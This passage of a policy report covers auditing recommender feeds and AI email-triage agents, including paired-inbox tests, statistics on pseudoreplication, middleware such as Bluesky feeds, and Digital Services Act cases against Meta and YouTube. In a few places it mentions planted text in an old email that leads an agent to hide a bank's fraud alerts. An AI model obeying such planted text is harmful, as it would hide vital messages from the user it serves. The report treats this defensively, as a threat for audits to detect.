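Mosnar and colleagues spent nine person-months on their TikTok replication, some of it working out what the original researchers had done. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to another's no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch each video. In some of the original set-ups, test accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of other videos, which may have given TikTok the opposite signal from the one the researchers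 intended.

TikTok had changed as well. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the structure of the web pages changed several times during the work. One original experiment had followed a sports event that was long over. The older studies had found that watching more than 75% of a video added little to its influence on the feed, but in 2025, watching a video four times had a strong effect.

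The replication leaves open whether TikTok's ranking had changed or the older methods had been wrong, because the original teams had not published the videos their accounts saw. A single audit of an AI inbox would have the same problem after the operator's next model update. Auditors who want to know whether a filter is improving need to keep their messages, code and results, and run the same test every few months.

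### Counting one observation many times

The results of a large audit can look certain and still be wrong. Many TikTok users believe that the platform quietly limits the reach of one side in political disputes. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested this with public view counts instead of test accounts. Every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts that took sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine, for a total of 556,946 observations.

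The first analysis used the usual method, comparing all the hourly figures from one side with all those from the other after adjusting for the number of followers. The pro-Palestinian side appeared to get less reach, with a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the side made no difference, so the evidence of suppression looked overwhelming.

But a video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as it was at two. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when an analysis treats such repeats as independent evidence. If there are m readings per video and the correlation between them is ρ, then

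effective number of observations = number of readings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

About 173,000 of the readings concerned videos on the three topics, roughly 184 per video, and readings of the same video had a correlation of 0.98. Adjusting for this correlation means dividing the number of readings by about 180, so they carry as much information as some 960 independent readings, hardly more than the number of videos (940). Those videos came from a few dozen accounts, and the number of independent members on each side is only the number of accounts on that side.

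Ibrahim and Girmay then reduced each account to a single figure, the median of its videos on the topic, and the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.81 for the 25 accounts on Israel and Palestine, and 0.71 for the 31 on Trump). Only 11 accounts had posted about immigration enforcement, too few to support a conclusion. They also assigned the accounts to sides at random 3,000 times, so that no real difference could exist. The pooled method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, while the comparison of accounts did so 4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

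The sides also differed in ways unrelated to suppression. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic, and their median follower count was 3.6 times as high. The researchers also collected the pro-Israeli videos much longer after they were posted, when they already had most of their views.

This result doesn't clear TikTok, because the study had so few accounts that it can rule out only a large gap, one in which a random account from one side would beat a random account from the other in more than about 75% of comparisons. A win rate of 65% would still fit the data. The method also can't detect demotion of individual posts within an account.

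The same formula applies to the spam study. With an assumed correlation of 0.9 between them, the 22 untouched Gmail accounts were equivalent to 22 / (1 + 21 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent accounts, so adding more would have provided almost no new information. The study's real sample was its 236 campaigns, or perhaps only the handful of marketing firms behind them.

### Researchers' access to platform data

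Ibrahim and Girmay point out that only a platform's own logs could distinguish demotion from a loss of audience interest. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request such logs from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This process is separate from the yearly audits these companies must commission.

Researchers can apply for non-public data through the national regulator where the platform is established, which for TikTok, Meta and Google is Ireland's. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, for example to elections or fundamental rights. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing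 them would endanger security or trade secrets.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers at nonprofits can use it too, and they don't need a regulator's approval first. Mosnar and colleagues read it as also allowing test accounts that break a platform's terms of service, if the research concerns systemic risks. The provision refers only to access to public data, so a platform could well dispute that reading.

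On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had breached the duty to share public data. It said the companies' procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta disagreed, and TikTok replied that looser safeguards could conflict with the GDPR. A company can answer preliminary findings or offer changes before a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover.

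Detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 let vetted researchers seek access to non-public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

None of this applies to private mailboxes. The Commission has not designated Gmail as a very large platform, and inbox contents aren't public. Anyone auditing an AI email agent still has to rely on test accounts and volunteers.

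### A paired-inbox test for an email agent

An auditor can run the test that Iqbal and colleagues could only describe, because the auditor can write the emails from both sides. The question could again be whether an agent favours large utilities over small local associations.

The auditor creates two inboxes with the same contacts, old mail and record of what the owner opened and answered. The auditor then registers 20 pairs of sender domains, naming one domain in each pair after an invented utility and the other after an invented association. Both domains in a pair have the same age, authentication records, mailing service and volume of mail. Finally, the auditor writes 100 notices about service interruptions, five for each pair.

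For each notice, one inbox receives the utility's version and the other receives the association's. The versions go to different inboxes because an agent might discard the second as a duplicate. The inboxes swap roles for half the notices to cancel out any difference between them. The auditor records whether the mail server refused each message, which folder or tab received it, and whether the agent mentioned it in a summary.

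| What the agent did with the two versions | Notices |
|---|---|
| Showed both | 60 |
| Discarded both | 25 |
| Showed only the utility's | 13 |
| Showed only the association's | 2 |

The agent showed 73 of the utilities' notices and 62 of the associations'. Only the 15 notices it treated differently are evidence of whether it favors one type of sender. It showed 13 of these only when they came from a utility and 2 only when they came from an association. If the sender made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time.

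That figure treats the 15 notices as independent, but some of them share a domain, so counting pairs of domains is safer. If nine pairs favoured the utility, one favoured the association and ten were tied, the probability of a result this uneven by chance is about 2%. This is less striking, but it keeps the auditor from blaming the agent for one badly configured domain. The auditor should also send identical copies of some notices from the same sender to both inboxes. If the agent shows four out of 30 such notices in only one inbox, this gives a rough idea of how often it treats identical notices differently.

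The test would miss suppression aimed at one real person. If an attacker adds a rule to one resident's mailbox that archives the bank's fraud alerts, the test inboxes won't have that rule and will still receive every alert sent to them. An operator could likewise attach an instruction to a single account. Adding test inboxes doesn't help, and donated data helps only if the victim donates. With 1.5 billion Gmail users, the chance that 1,000 random volunteers include one particular person is less than one in a million.

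Someone who suspects that an agent is hiding their mail could copy their mailbox to a new account, much as Kaplan and colleagues copied TikTok histories, and have the same message sent to both. If only the original account hides the message, the cause is something attached to that account, such as a rule. If both hide it, the cause may be in the mail itself, for example an old email with planted text that tells the agent to ignore the bank. The person could then find the email responsible by deleting old mail from the copy in batches and having the message sent again after each one.

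## Filters chosen from third parties

An auditor can publish a finding that a triage agent favours large utilities, but the operator still controls the filter. Middleware, which here means third-party software that users choose to filter or rank items in place of the platform's own system, would let them replace that filter.

The idea gained wide attention in 2020 through a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The group proposed "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers", as Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) recount in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*. The group was mainly concerned about political power. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Fukuyama argues that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress. Keller (2021), in *The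 Future of Platform Power*, imagines what users might choose instead, such as a racial-justice group's view of YouTube, a news organisation's fact-checks on top of Google News, or a child-friendly version of Facebook from Disney.

### From the platform to the user

Middleware works in four steps:

1. The platform gives an outside service access to the items, usually through a programming interface.
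2. The service ranks the items, labels them or leaves some out.
3. The platform's app, or another one, displays the result.
4. The user chooses the service, and can switch to another or combine several.

Most large platforms don't fully allow the first step, and Hogg and colleagues note that X has become more restrictive. Just Security's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* (2025) gives the example of Block Party, an app that once let users clear trolls from their X feeds.

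Developers therefore often build tools that work on what the platform has already sent to the user's browser. In 2021, for example, NewsGuard's browser plug-in rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources. Other extensions hide or re-sort posts in a feed, but as Gamba and colleagues point out, they can't detect which other posts the platform considered. If the platform never sends the housing cooperative's post to a resident's browser, an extension can't show it.

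### Bluesky's feeds and labels

Bluesky, a microblogging service similar to X, stores posts and likes in public repositories and merges new ones into a public stream called the firehose. Anyone can run a feed generator, a program that reads the firehose and returns a list of posts for the app to display. Anyone can also run a labeller, which attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts or accounts. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), users can subscribe to several labellers at once, and each user's settings determine how the app applies the labels. It can hide a labelled post, put a warning over it or just show the label.

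A resident could subscribe to a feed of all posts that mention the street name and the word "water", and see the cooperative's post there even if Bluesky's own ranking had buried it.

Bluesky had about 48 million registered accounts at the start of December 2026, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats*. Many are inactive. Rojas (2026), in *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months*, reported in October that monthly active users had fallen by more than half from their peak.

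Few custom feeds have a large audience. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 feeds and counted likes as subscribers, because Bluesky doesn't publish who reads a feed. Only 49,069 feeds had any likes, and among those the median was three. 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Likes probably understate readership, but the gap between the top feeds and the rest is large.

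MySky, one of the busier feeds, has over 60,000 daily users, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts, for example from accounts the user follows. It then scores each post for how likely the user is to engage with it and how constructive it is, and reorders the list so that no author or topic dominates. Users can adjust each stage, and a panel explains how each post reached its position. The code is open, so outsiders can check the explanation against the program, which they can't do on TikTok or Facebook. Like those platforms' explanations, the panel covers only posts that made it into the feed.

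Labels are easier to audit than rankings because every labeller publishes a log of its decisions. Bluesky's own moderation service, which is on by default, applied 16.49 million labels in 2025, 95% of them automatically (Bluesky, 2026). In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) read 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the decisions. Roughly one labelled post in six therefore seemed not to deserve its label, which is the important result for someone worried about discards. They also read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had labelled. The researchers judged the posts themselves, and people differ about what counts as rude.

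Bluesky also runs labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national legal demands. The app applies them to anyone who connects from those countries, and users can't change the settings. Singh and colleagues found that these labellers had issued 115 labels in total, 112 to hide a post or account and three to take one down. This comes close to targeted suppression, since the labels hide a few chosen items from everyone in one country, yet the researchers could count them all. The labelling logs don't cover ranking, so they don't show when Bluesky's main feed places a post very low.

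### Outside filters for email

Email has had something like middleware for decades. The IMAP protocol lets people receive mail through Gmail and have another company's software, such as SaneBox, sort it. The three assistants Siegler tried do similar work with AI.

An outside agent with full access to the mailbox can read the spam folder, the archive and the messages that Gmail filed under Updates, all of which Gmail's AI Inbox ignores. It could therefore still find the water notice there. It could not find a notice that Gmail's server refused.

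### Checking one filter against another

A second filter is useful even to someone who is happy with the first. Suppose agents A and B sort the same 6,000 messages without seeing each other's decisions. A shows 900 wanted messages, B shows 800, and 762 of these are the same. The total number of wanted messages is then roughly

total wanted ≈ (shown by A × shown by B) / shown by both = 900 × 800 / 762 ≈ 945

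B showed 762 of the 900 wanted messages that A showed, or 84.7%. If B does equally well on the messages A missed, then the 800 wanted messages B showed are 84.7% of all the wanted messages, which makes the total 945. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

| Wanted messages | B showed | B discarded | Total |
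|---|---|---|---|
| A showed | 762 | 138 | 900 |
| A discarded | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 800 | 145 | 945 |

The estimate implies that A missed 45 wanted messages. Nobody has seen the seven that both agents discarded, but the other 38 are in B's selection, where the user can read them. If B also shows 200 unwanted messages that A discarded, the user has 238 extra messages to check, which takes about 20 minutes at five seconds each. A random sample of 238 of A's discards would contain only two or three wanted messages.

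If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, the estimate is also precise, with a margin of error of about six messages either way. A random sample of 300 discards could only place the number of missed messages between 9 and 130.

A second agent is particularly good at exposing targeted suppression. If an attacker gets agent A to hide three bank alerts, and agent B has an 84.7% chance of showing each one, the chance that B shows at least one is over 99%. The monthly sample of 300 had a 19% chance of including at least one. The user doesn't need to suspect anything, because the alerts appear among the messages that only B showed.

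### Filters that make the same mistakes

If a vague subject line or an unfamiliar sender confuses both agents, B will also discard many of the messages that A missed. Suppose A still shows 900 wanted messages and B 800, but 785 of them are the same:

900 × 800 / 785 ≈ 917

A now seems to have missed only 17 messages, but it actually missed 45. B recovers 15 of them, and both miss the other 30. The calculated margin of error shrinks to about three messages, so the wrong estimate looks more certain than the right one did.

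The worst case is a filter that works on another filter's output. If B receives only the 1,500 messages that A showed, all 800 wanted messages that B finds are also among A's 900. The formula then gives 900 × 800 / 800 = 900, so A appears to have missed nothing. An extension that re-sorts a social media feed has this problem.

Two assistants from different companies may also be less independent than they look. Many start-ups rent a language model from one of a few large AI companies instead of training their own. Two assistants that use the same model would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as treating a plainly formatted notice as bulk mail. Text planted in an email to trick one might well trick the other. Pairing assistants that use different models would be better, though those models were trained on much of the same text and could still make similar mistakes.

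Filters can also share a fault because they use the same supplier, as rival email services probably did with the spam blocklist that flagged Republican fundraising emails in 2025. Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to one company, Hive, and turns the results into labels. If other labellers bought the same service, subscribing to several would add little protection against Hive's errors. Keller raised a similar concern about middleware in general. Providers could save money by sharing a database of facts about posts, but the database might also spread the big platforms' judgements.

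A weaker filter can therefore be the better check. Suppose B is a simple word-based filter that shows only 600 of the 945 wanted messages, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's. It would still show about 29 of the 45 that A missed, almost twice as many as the stronger agent, whose mistakes resemble A's.

Mistakes that both filters make can also hide a bias against a group of senders. Of the 90 wanted messages from small local organisations, A showed 70. If B showed 66, including 63 that A also showed, the formula gives a total of about 73. A's recall for local senders then appears to be 95%, when it is really 78%.

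Users can detect shared mistakes by sampling the messages that both agents discarded. A sample of 300 would contain about two wanted messages if the agents made the same mistakes, and usually none if their mistakes were unrelated.

### How platforms withdraw access

Ad blockers are middleware that hundreds of millions of people could install without asking the websites involved, and their history shows how the owner of the underlying software can limit such tools. In 2019, Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for Chrome extensions. Under the earlier rules, an ad blocker could inspect each request a web page made and cancel it. Under Manifest V3, it must give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome limits the number of rules and applies them itself.

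Google said the change would improve security and speed. Both reasons have some merit, because malicious extensions could also use the old interface, and about 90% of the rules in EasyList, the standard public blocking list, went unused in typical browsing. But Google is also the largest seller of the advertising that its browser's standards govern. According to Gamba and colleagues, developers disagree about how much blocking power the change removed. Users who want full blocking can still switch to Firefox, which kept the old interface.

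A mail provider could restrict outside agents in a similar way. If it replaced full mailbox access with an interface that accepted a list of 1,000 rules about senders, a fixed allow-list would still work, but an agent could no longer read each message and compare its choices with the provider's.

AI agents increasingly reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others soon adopted. A company that supports MCP runs a server that gives agents a list of tools, such as one for searching messages. If a mail company's search tool covers only the inbox, an agent that relies on it can't check the spam folder.

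In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose changes, and the notes of technical meetings are public. But a board of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, controls the budget, strategic investments and membership criteria. Gamba and colleagues object that user organisations have no formal standing and that nobody can challenge a technical decision on the grounds that it harms users. They want both to change while the protocol is still new.

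Their warning is a forecast based on older technologies, and they describe no case in which the foundation has restricted agents to suit its members. The protocol is openly licensed, and anyone can run their own agent and servers. For most people the more immediate limit is the company that hosts their agent, because it decides which servers the agent may contact. A user whose assistant can't connect to a second mail filter would have to switch assistants to use one.

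### Privacy, cost and bubbles

Platforms have a serious reason to refuse access because a user's feed contains other people's private posts. Keller gives the example of a cousin who shares breastfeeding photos with a few friends on Facebook. If one of those friends signs up for middleware, the provider could see the photos too. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on Facebook users' friends in much the same way.

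Fukuyama says that providers should not see friends' private posts. This protects friends' privacy but weakens the filter. Keller cites data in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom about 54 posted publicly, so a provider might miss posts from more than 80% of them. If a post were missing, the user couldn't tell whether the filter had discarded it or never received it.

Email raises the same problem, since a neighbour who writes to a resident about an illness hasn't agreed to let another company read the message. Adding a second agent as a check lets one more company read it. A small model on the resident's own computer would avoid this, and it might also make different mistakes from a large commercial one.

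A similar project failed in the early 2000s. The Internet Content Rating Association hoped that churches, charities and others would rate websites so that people could choose whose ratings to follow, but the raters never turned up because the work was hard and unpaid. Bluesky has attracted volunteers, but money is a problem there too. Running MySky's full system costs thousands of dollars a month. The developer of another popular tool told Zhou and colleagues that donations no longer covered the cost of the servers. A creator with one of the largest news feeds earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from advertising and gave about half of it away.

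Fukuyama has suggested that governments might require platforms to share advertising revenue with middleware providers. Email agents have less need for shared revenue, because each processes a single mailbox and the user can pay for it directly. Language models also make it much cheaper to interpret references that depend on context, such as a Brazilian song lyric or extremist slang. But if every provider uses the same few models, their filters will tend to make the same mistakes.

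Critics also worry that people will choose filters that feed them misinformation or confirm what they already believe. According to Tech Policy Press' *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*, Fukuyama replies that policy should not try to suppress harmful but legal speech, and that middleware aims only to reduce the platforms' power to amplify it. His reply defends free choice but doesn't rebut the prediction that some people will choose badly. A bias people choose is at least easier to notice than a hidden one. Someone who subscribes to a party's feed knows roughly what it omits, while someone whose email agent neglects local associations probably doesn't know that it does.

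### New gatekeepers

Middleware can also concentrate power in new places. One tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of Bluesky's custom feeds in 2024. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators, of whom only three had built their own systems, and many of the others struggled with even simple filters. Bluesky's own Discover feed has long had data on clicks and views that outside feeds lacked, although the company has begun to share some of it. When Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, the most-liked custom feed was a personalised "For You" feed, much like those on the big platforms.

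Bluesky users can leave a feed they don't trust without losing their account or the people they follow, and email users can disconnect an outside agent and keep their mailbox. But they need a reason to leave, and a provider's incentives may be hard to see. In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, began to let "non-intrusive" advertisements through by default and charged larger advertisers for a place on the list of exempt ads. German courts upheld the practice. An email agent could make a similar deal with senders, and its users would see a few more promotions without knowing why. A second agent that took no such payments would show the difference within a month, since the paying senders would keep appearing in one selection and not the other.

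## What the Digital Services Act requires of ranked feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of ranked feeds two rights. They can read the main criteria behind the ranking, and on the largest services they can choose a version that doesn't rely on a profile of them. Most disputes so far have been about how easy that choice must be to find and whether the app has to remember it. The Act does not require platforms to let users replace the ranking with an outside filter, so users can do this only where the platform allows it.

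### The two duties

Both duties concern recommender systems. The Act defines one as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest items or to decide their order or prominence. The definition covers search results within the platform.

Article 27 requires a platform that uses a recommender system to set out the system's main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language. According to the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), the platform must explain why it suggests certain items, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It must also list any options users have to change those parameters.

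The law firm Freshfields notes that the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to disclose every parameter or the weights. A sentence such as "We consider the posts you have liked, because likes help us predict what will interest you" might largely satisfy the requirement.

Article 27 doesn't require a platform to offer more than one ranking. If it offers several, users must be able to select and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the platform ranks the items.

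Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that isn't based on profiling as defined in the GDPR. A platform that ranks its home feed, short videos and comments with separate systems therefore needs such an option for each.

Article 25 adds a general ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR already covers.

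In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its shop's designation as a very large platform or, failing that, the Article 38 duty to offer an option without profiling. The court dismissed the case.

### Which services are covered

Under the Act, an online platform stores what its users provide and makes it available to the public at their request. Social networks, video sites and marketplaces qualify. Small businesses are exempt from Article 27. Article 38 applies only to services above the 45-million-user threshold that have been designated by the European Commission. There were 28 such services by the end of August 2026.

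Email is outside both duties because the sender decides who receives a message. As far as this Act is concerned, Gmail can sort, rank and summarise a user's mail without publishing its criteria or offering an order that ignores the user's habits. Google lists the signals behind its importance markers, but Article 27 wouldn't stop it from removing that page. When one company runs several services, the Act applies only to those within its scope, so the designation of YouTube creates no duties for Gmail.

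Under the recitals in the Council of the EU text, a group chat is public only if people who ask to join get in without anyone deciding whom to admit. A residents' group whose administrator approves each new member is therefore private. A channel that anyone in the neighbourhood can join is public, and Article 27 would probably apply if the app ranked its posts.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, it is the first AI chatbot to be designated. The press release, reproduced in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027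 to comply with the additional duties.

The designation may cover only part of ChatGPT. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, and other people there use ChatGPT without it. The Commission has designated only part of a product before, covering Snapchat's social network but not its messaging. OpenAI must assess the risks of its search service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when they discuss with it whom to vote for.

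The label "search engine" also affects what users can demand. Article 27 requires online platforms to publish their parameters, and Freshfields reads this duty as not extending to search engines. Suppose ChatGPT finds 200 web pages about roadworks in a resident's street and bases its answer on five. On that reading, Article 27 would not oblige OpenAI to explain in its terms how ChatGPT chose the five.

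Article 38 names search engines, so OpenAI should have to offer search results that don't depend on a profile, for example by ignoring what ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations. This isn't certain, because the Act defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses. A literal reading of that definition would leave Article 38 with no effect on search engines, so a court would probably reject that reading.

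The designation is unlikely to help people who let ChatGPT sort their email. The Act defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites, but an assistant that triages a mailbox searches only that mailbox. OpenAI would have to consider email triage only if the Commission treated it as a related system.

For web search, the most useful duty may be the risk assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, because the Act lists media pluralism among the interests to protect. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using its access to platform data to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above search results, draw readers away from news sites. Such work could reveal a systematic bias against a type of publisher.

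### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, because the Netherlands was to elect a new parliament on 29 October. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, and *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, a non-binding European Commission overview, lists both among the platforms that offer them. Bits of Freedom complained that users could hardly find these feeds or stay in them. The apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section, and on Facebook the alternative was behind a label that just read "Feeds".

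The district court ruled on 2 October that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* sets out the court's reasoning. Choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act, so the court found it implausible that a user who opens another section means to undo that choice. Having to choose again every time "leads to choice fatigue", which the court also considered contrary to Article 25.

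The court gave Meta two weeks to comply with two orders. Meta's apps and websites had to remember a user's choice, even after the user closed them. Meta also had to make the option directly and easily accessible in the places where the court had found it inadequate: Instagram's home page on Android, the Reels video sections of both services, and Facebook's home page. The court cited Meta's own comment sections as a model, where users could switch between "For you" and "Latest" with a tap. If Meta failed to comply, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

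Meta had argued that any measures should end with the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. It appealed, and on 28 October the appeal court suspended the orders until 31 December. DutchNews.nl's *Meta has until year end to give Dutch users control of feeds* (2025) reports that Meta had cited "practical and technical reasons". The Dutch voted the next day, so the orders changed nothing for the election that had made the case urgent.

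Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling. According to Bits of Freedom (2026), most Dutch users can now choose between a feed that Meta compiles from their profile and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. About 4% had to wait until at least mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs.

One working day before the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, but told the court that it still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. The appeal was therefore mostly about whether the case was urgent and how high the penalties should be. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders, holding that stopping an ongoing breach is urgent by nature, whether or not an election is near.

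The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would owe only if it disobeyed the orders. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the maximum after 100 days instead of 50, and would owe nothing more for disobeying after that.

Bits of Freedom lost on two other points. It argued that users of Instagram's iPhone app wouldn't realise that a small "v" next to "For you" opened a menu containing the feed without profiling. The court found it plausible that people recognise the symbol, so platforms can apparently put the option one tap away behind an arrow. Bits of Freedom also complained that this feed lacked important functions, but the court set the complaint aside because the group had not attached a claim to it. It is therefore still unclear whether a court would accept an alternative that is easy to find but unpleasant to use.

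Meta has said it is "confident in our compliance with the DSA", according to the trade publication PYMNTS, citing Reuters. In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the version used in the rest of the EU. A win for Bits of Freedom could influence how other countries apply the two articles, though the rulings so far are provisional and cover one company in one country.

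### YouTube's empty home page

In March 2026 the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) complained to the Belgian regulator about YouTube. Its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) describes tests of the website and apps in February. To get recommendations without profiling, users had to switch off YouTube History, the list of videos they have watched, and lose that record. This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. According to EDRi, none of those screens mentioned that an option without profiling existed.

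Users who had turned off the history saw an almost blank home page with a prompt to turn it back on, which took two clicks. YouTube still recommended videos beside whatever they were watching, presumably without using a profile. EDRi argues that YouTube therefore provides no alternative for its home page, although Article 38 requires one for each recommender system. It contrasts this with LinkedIn, where a menu at the top of the feed offers "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first".

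The complaint presents only one side. Google could answer that a page with no recommendations involves no profiling, or that turning off the watch history used for profiling is an understandable, if crude, way to stop it. The first answer is weak because Article 38 requires a service to "provide" an option, and a blank page gives users nothing to use. The second doesn't explain why people who want to keep a list of watched videos must let YouTube use it for recommendations, since Google could keep the list and ignore it when ranking.

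The accessibility claim looks stronger still, since an option that the interface never mentions can hardly be "directly and easily accessible". The legal basis is less certain for EDRi's request that the choice apply permanently and across all devices. EDRi concedes that the Act doesn't explicitly give users a right to make the feed without profiling their default, and derives one from Articles 25 and 27(3), much as the Amsterdam court did.

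EDRi also wants the regulator to ask the Commission to examine the matter. By late July 2026, according to Fabbri, the Commission had not officially interpreted Article 27(3). In August 2025 it had invited bids for research on topics including how often people switch to a feed without profiling. In its preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, it criticised "highly personalised recommendations", but as part of a case about addictive design.

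Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to see how platforms redesign their services before it describes a compliant feed, because platforms could easily challenge such a description on technical grounds. This is a reasonable guess, but that approach would leave private groups to pay for the test cases.

### What the auditors checked

Under Article 37, the largest services must pay for a yearly independent audit of these duties and many others. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following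 them.

Solarova and colleagues read the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok, and the two firms approached the same duty in quite different ways.

| Service | Auditor | What the auditor reported on the choice of feed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options influence the main parameters |
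| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Inspected the services and found a control that was available and "directly and easily accessible" |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence that the options had worked properly throughout the period |

EY's test of YouTube was the most direct because it looked at the feed itself. But EY gave no figure for how much the recommendations changed, and a small change would have been enough to support its conclusion. EDRi's complaint is mainly about how hard the options are to find, and EY didn't report on that, at least in the passage that Solarova and colleagues quote.

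EY's finding on Meta contradicts the Amsterdam ruling of October 2025, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the audit period ended 15 months before the ruling and Meta may have changed its apps in between. Still, the court examined the services section by section and device by device, while EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram are nearly identical. EY confirmed that users could change their option at any time, but the court considered whether the change lasted.

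KPMG was the only auditor to admit that it couldn't follow a ranking system that changed all year, and its client, TikTok, got the worse result. Solarova and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere in the reports. Auditors reached negative conclusions where they acknowledged the limits of their tests and positive ones where they made claims without supporting figures. A company that chooses and pays its auditor might therefore prefer one that is less open about those limits. However, the comparison covers only four reports, and Solarova and colleagues couldn't see the confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough tests. Later audits may also have improved.

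The audit methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow. Auditors inspect documents and code samples, interview managers and repeat procedures to check that they work. These methods can establish that a menu contains an option without profiling, but not that the option ignores the user's profile. Solarova and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed measure of when a feed counts as profiled.

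Test accounts could fill much of this gap. An auditor could create four accounts that follow the same 50 people, then use two to watch cooking videos and two to watch football videos for two weeks. The auditor would then switch all four to the feed without profiling and count how many of the first 100 posts each pair has in common.

| | The two cooking accounts | A cooking and a football account |
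|---|---|---|
| Profiled feed | 60 in common | 5 in common |
| Alternative feed, if it ignores the profile | 60 in common | about 60 in common |
| Alternative feed, if it still uses the profile | 60 in common | 25 in common |

The numbers would vary more with real accounts, so the auditor would need many accounts of each kind. Repeating the test monthly would also show whether the option stopped working after an update, which KPMG could not rule out.

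### A feed without profiling is still filtered

A feed option can comply with Article 38 and still leave out most of what a user would want to see. The article requires only that the option not be based on profiling. The option doesn't have to be chronological or complete, and Meta's chronological feed is only one way to comply.

Suppose again that the accounts a resident follows have posted 40 times since yesterday, including two posts from the housing cooperative. A platform could offer several kinds of feed without building a profile of the resident.

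| Feed without profiling | What decides the selection | Cooperative's posts shown |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from followed accounts, newest first | The resident's list of accounts | 2, if the resident scrolls through all 40 |
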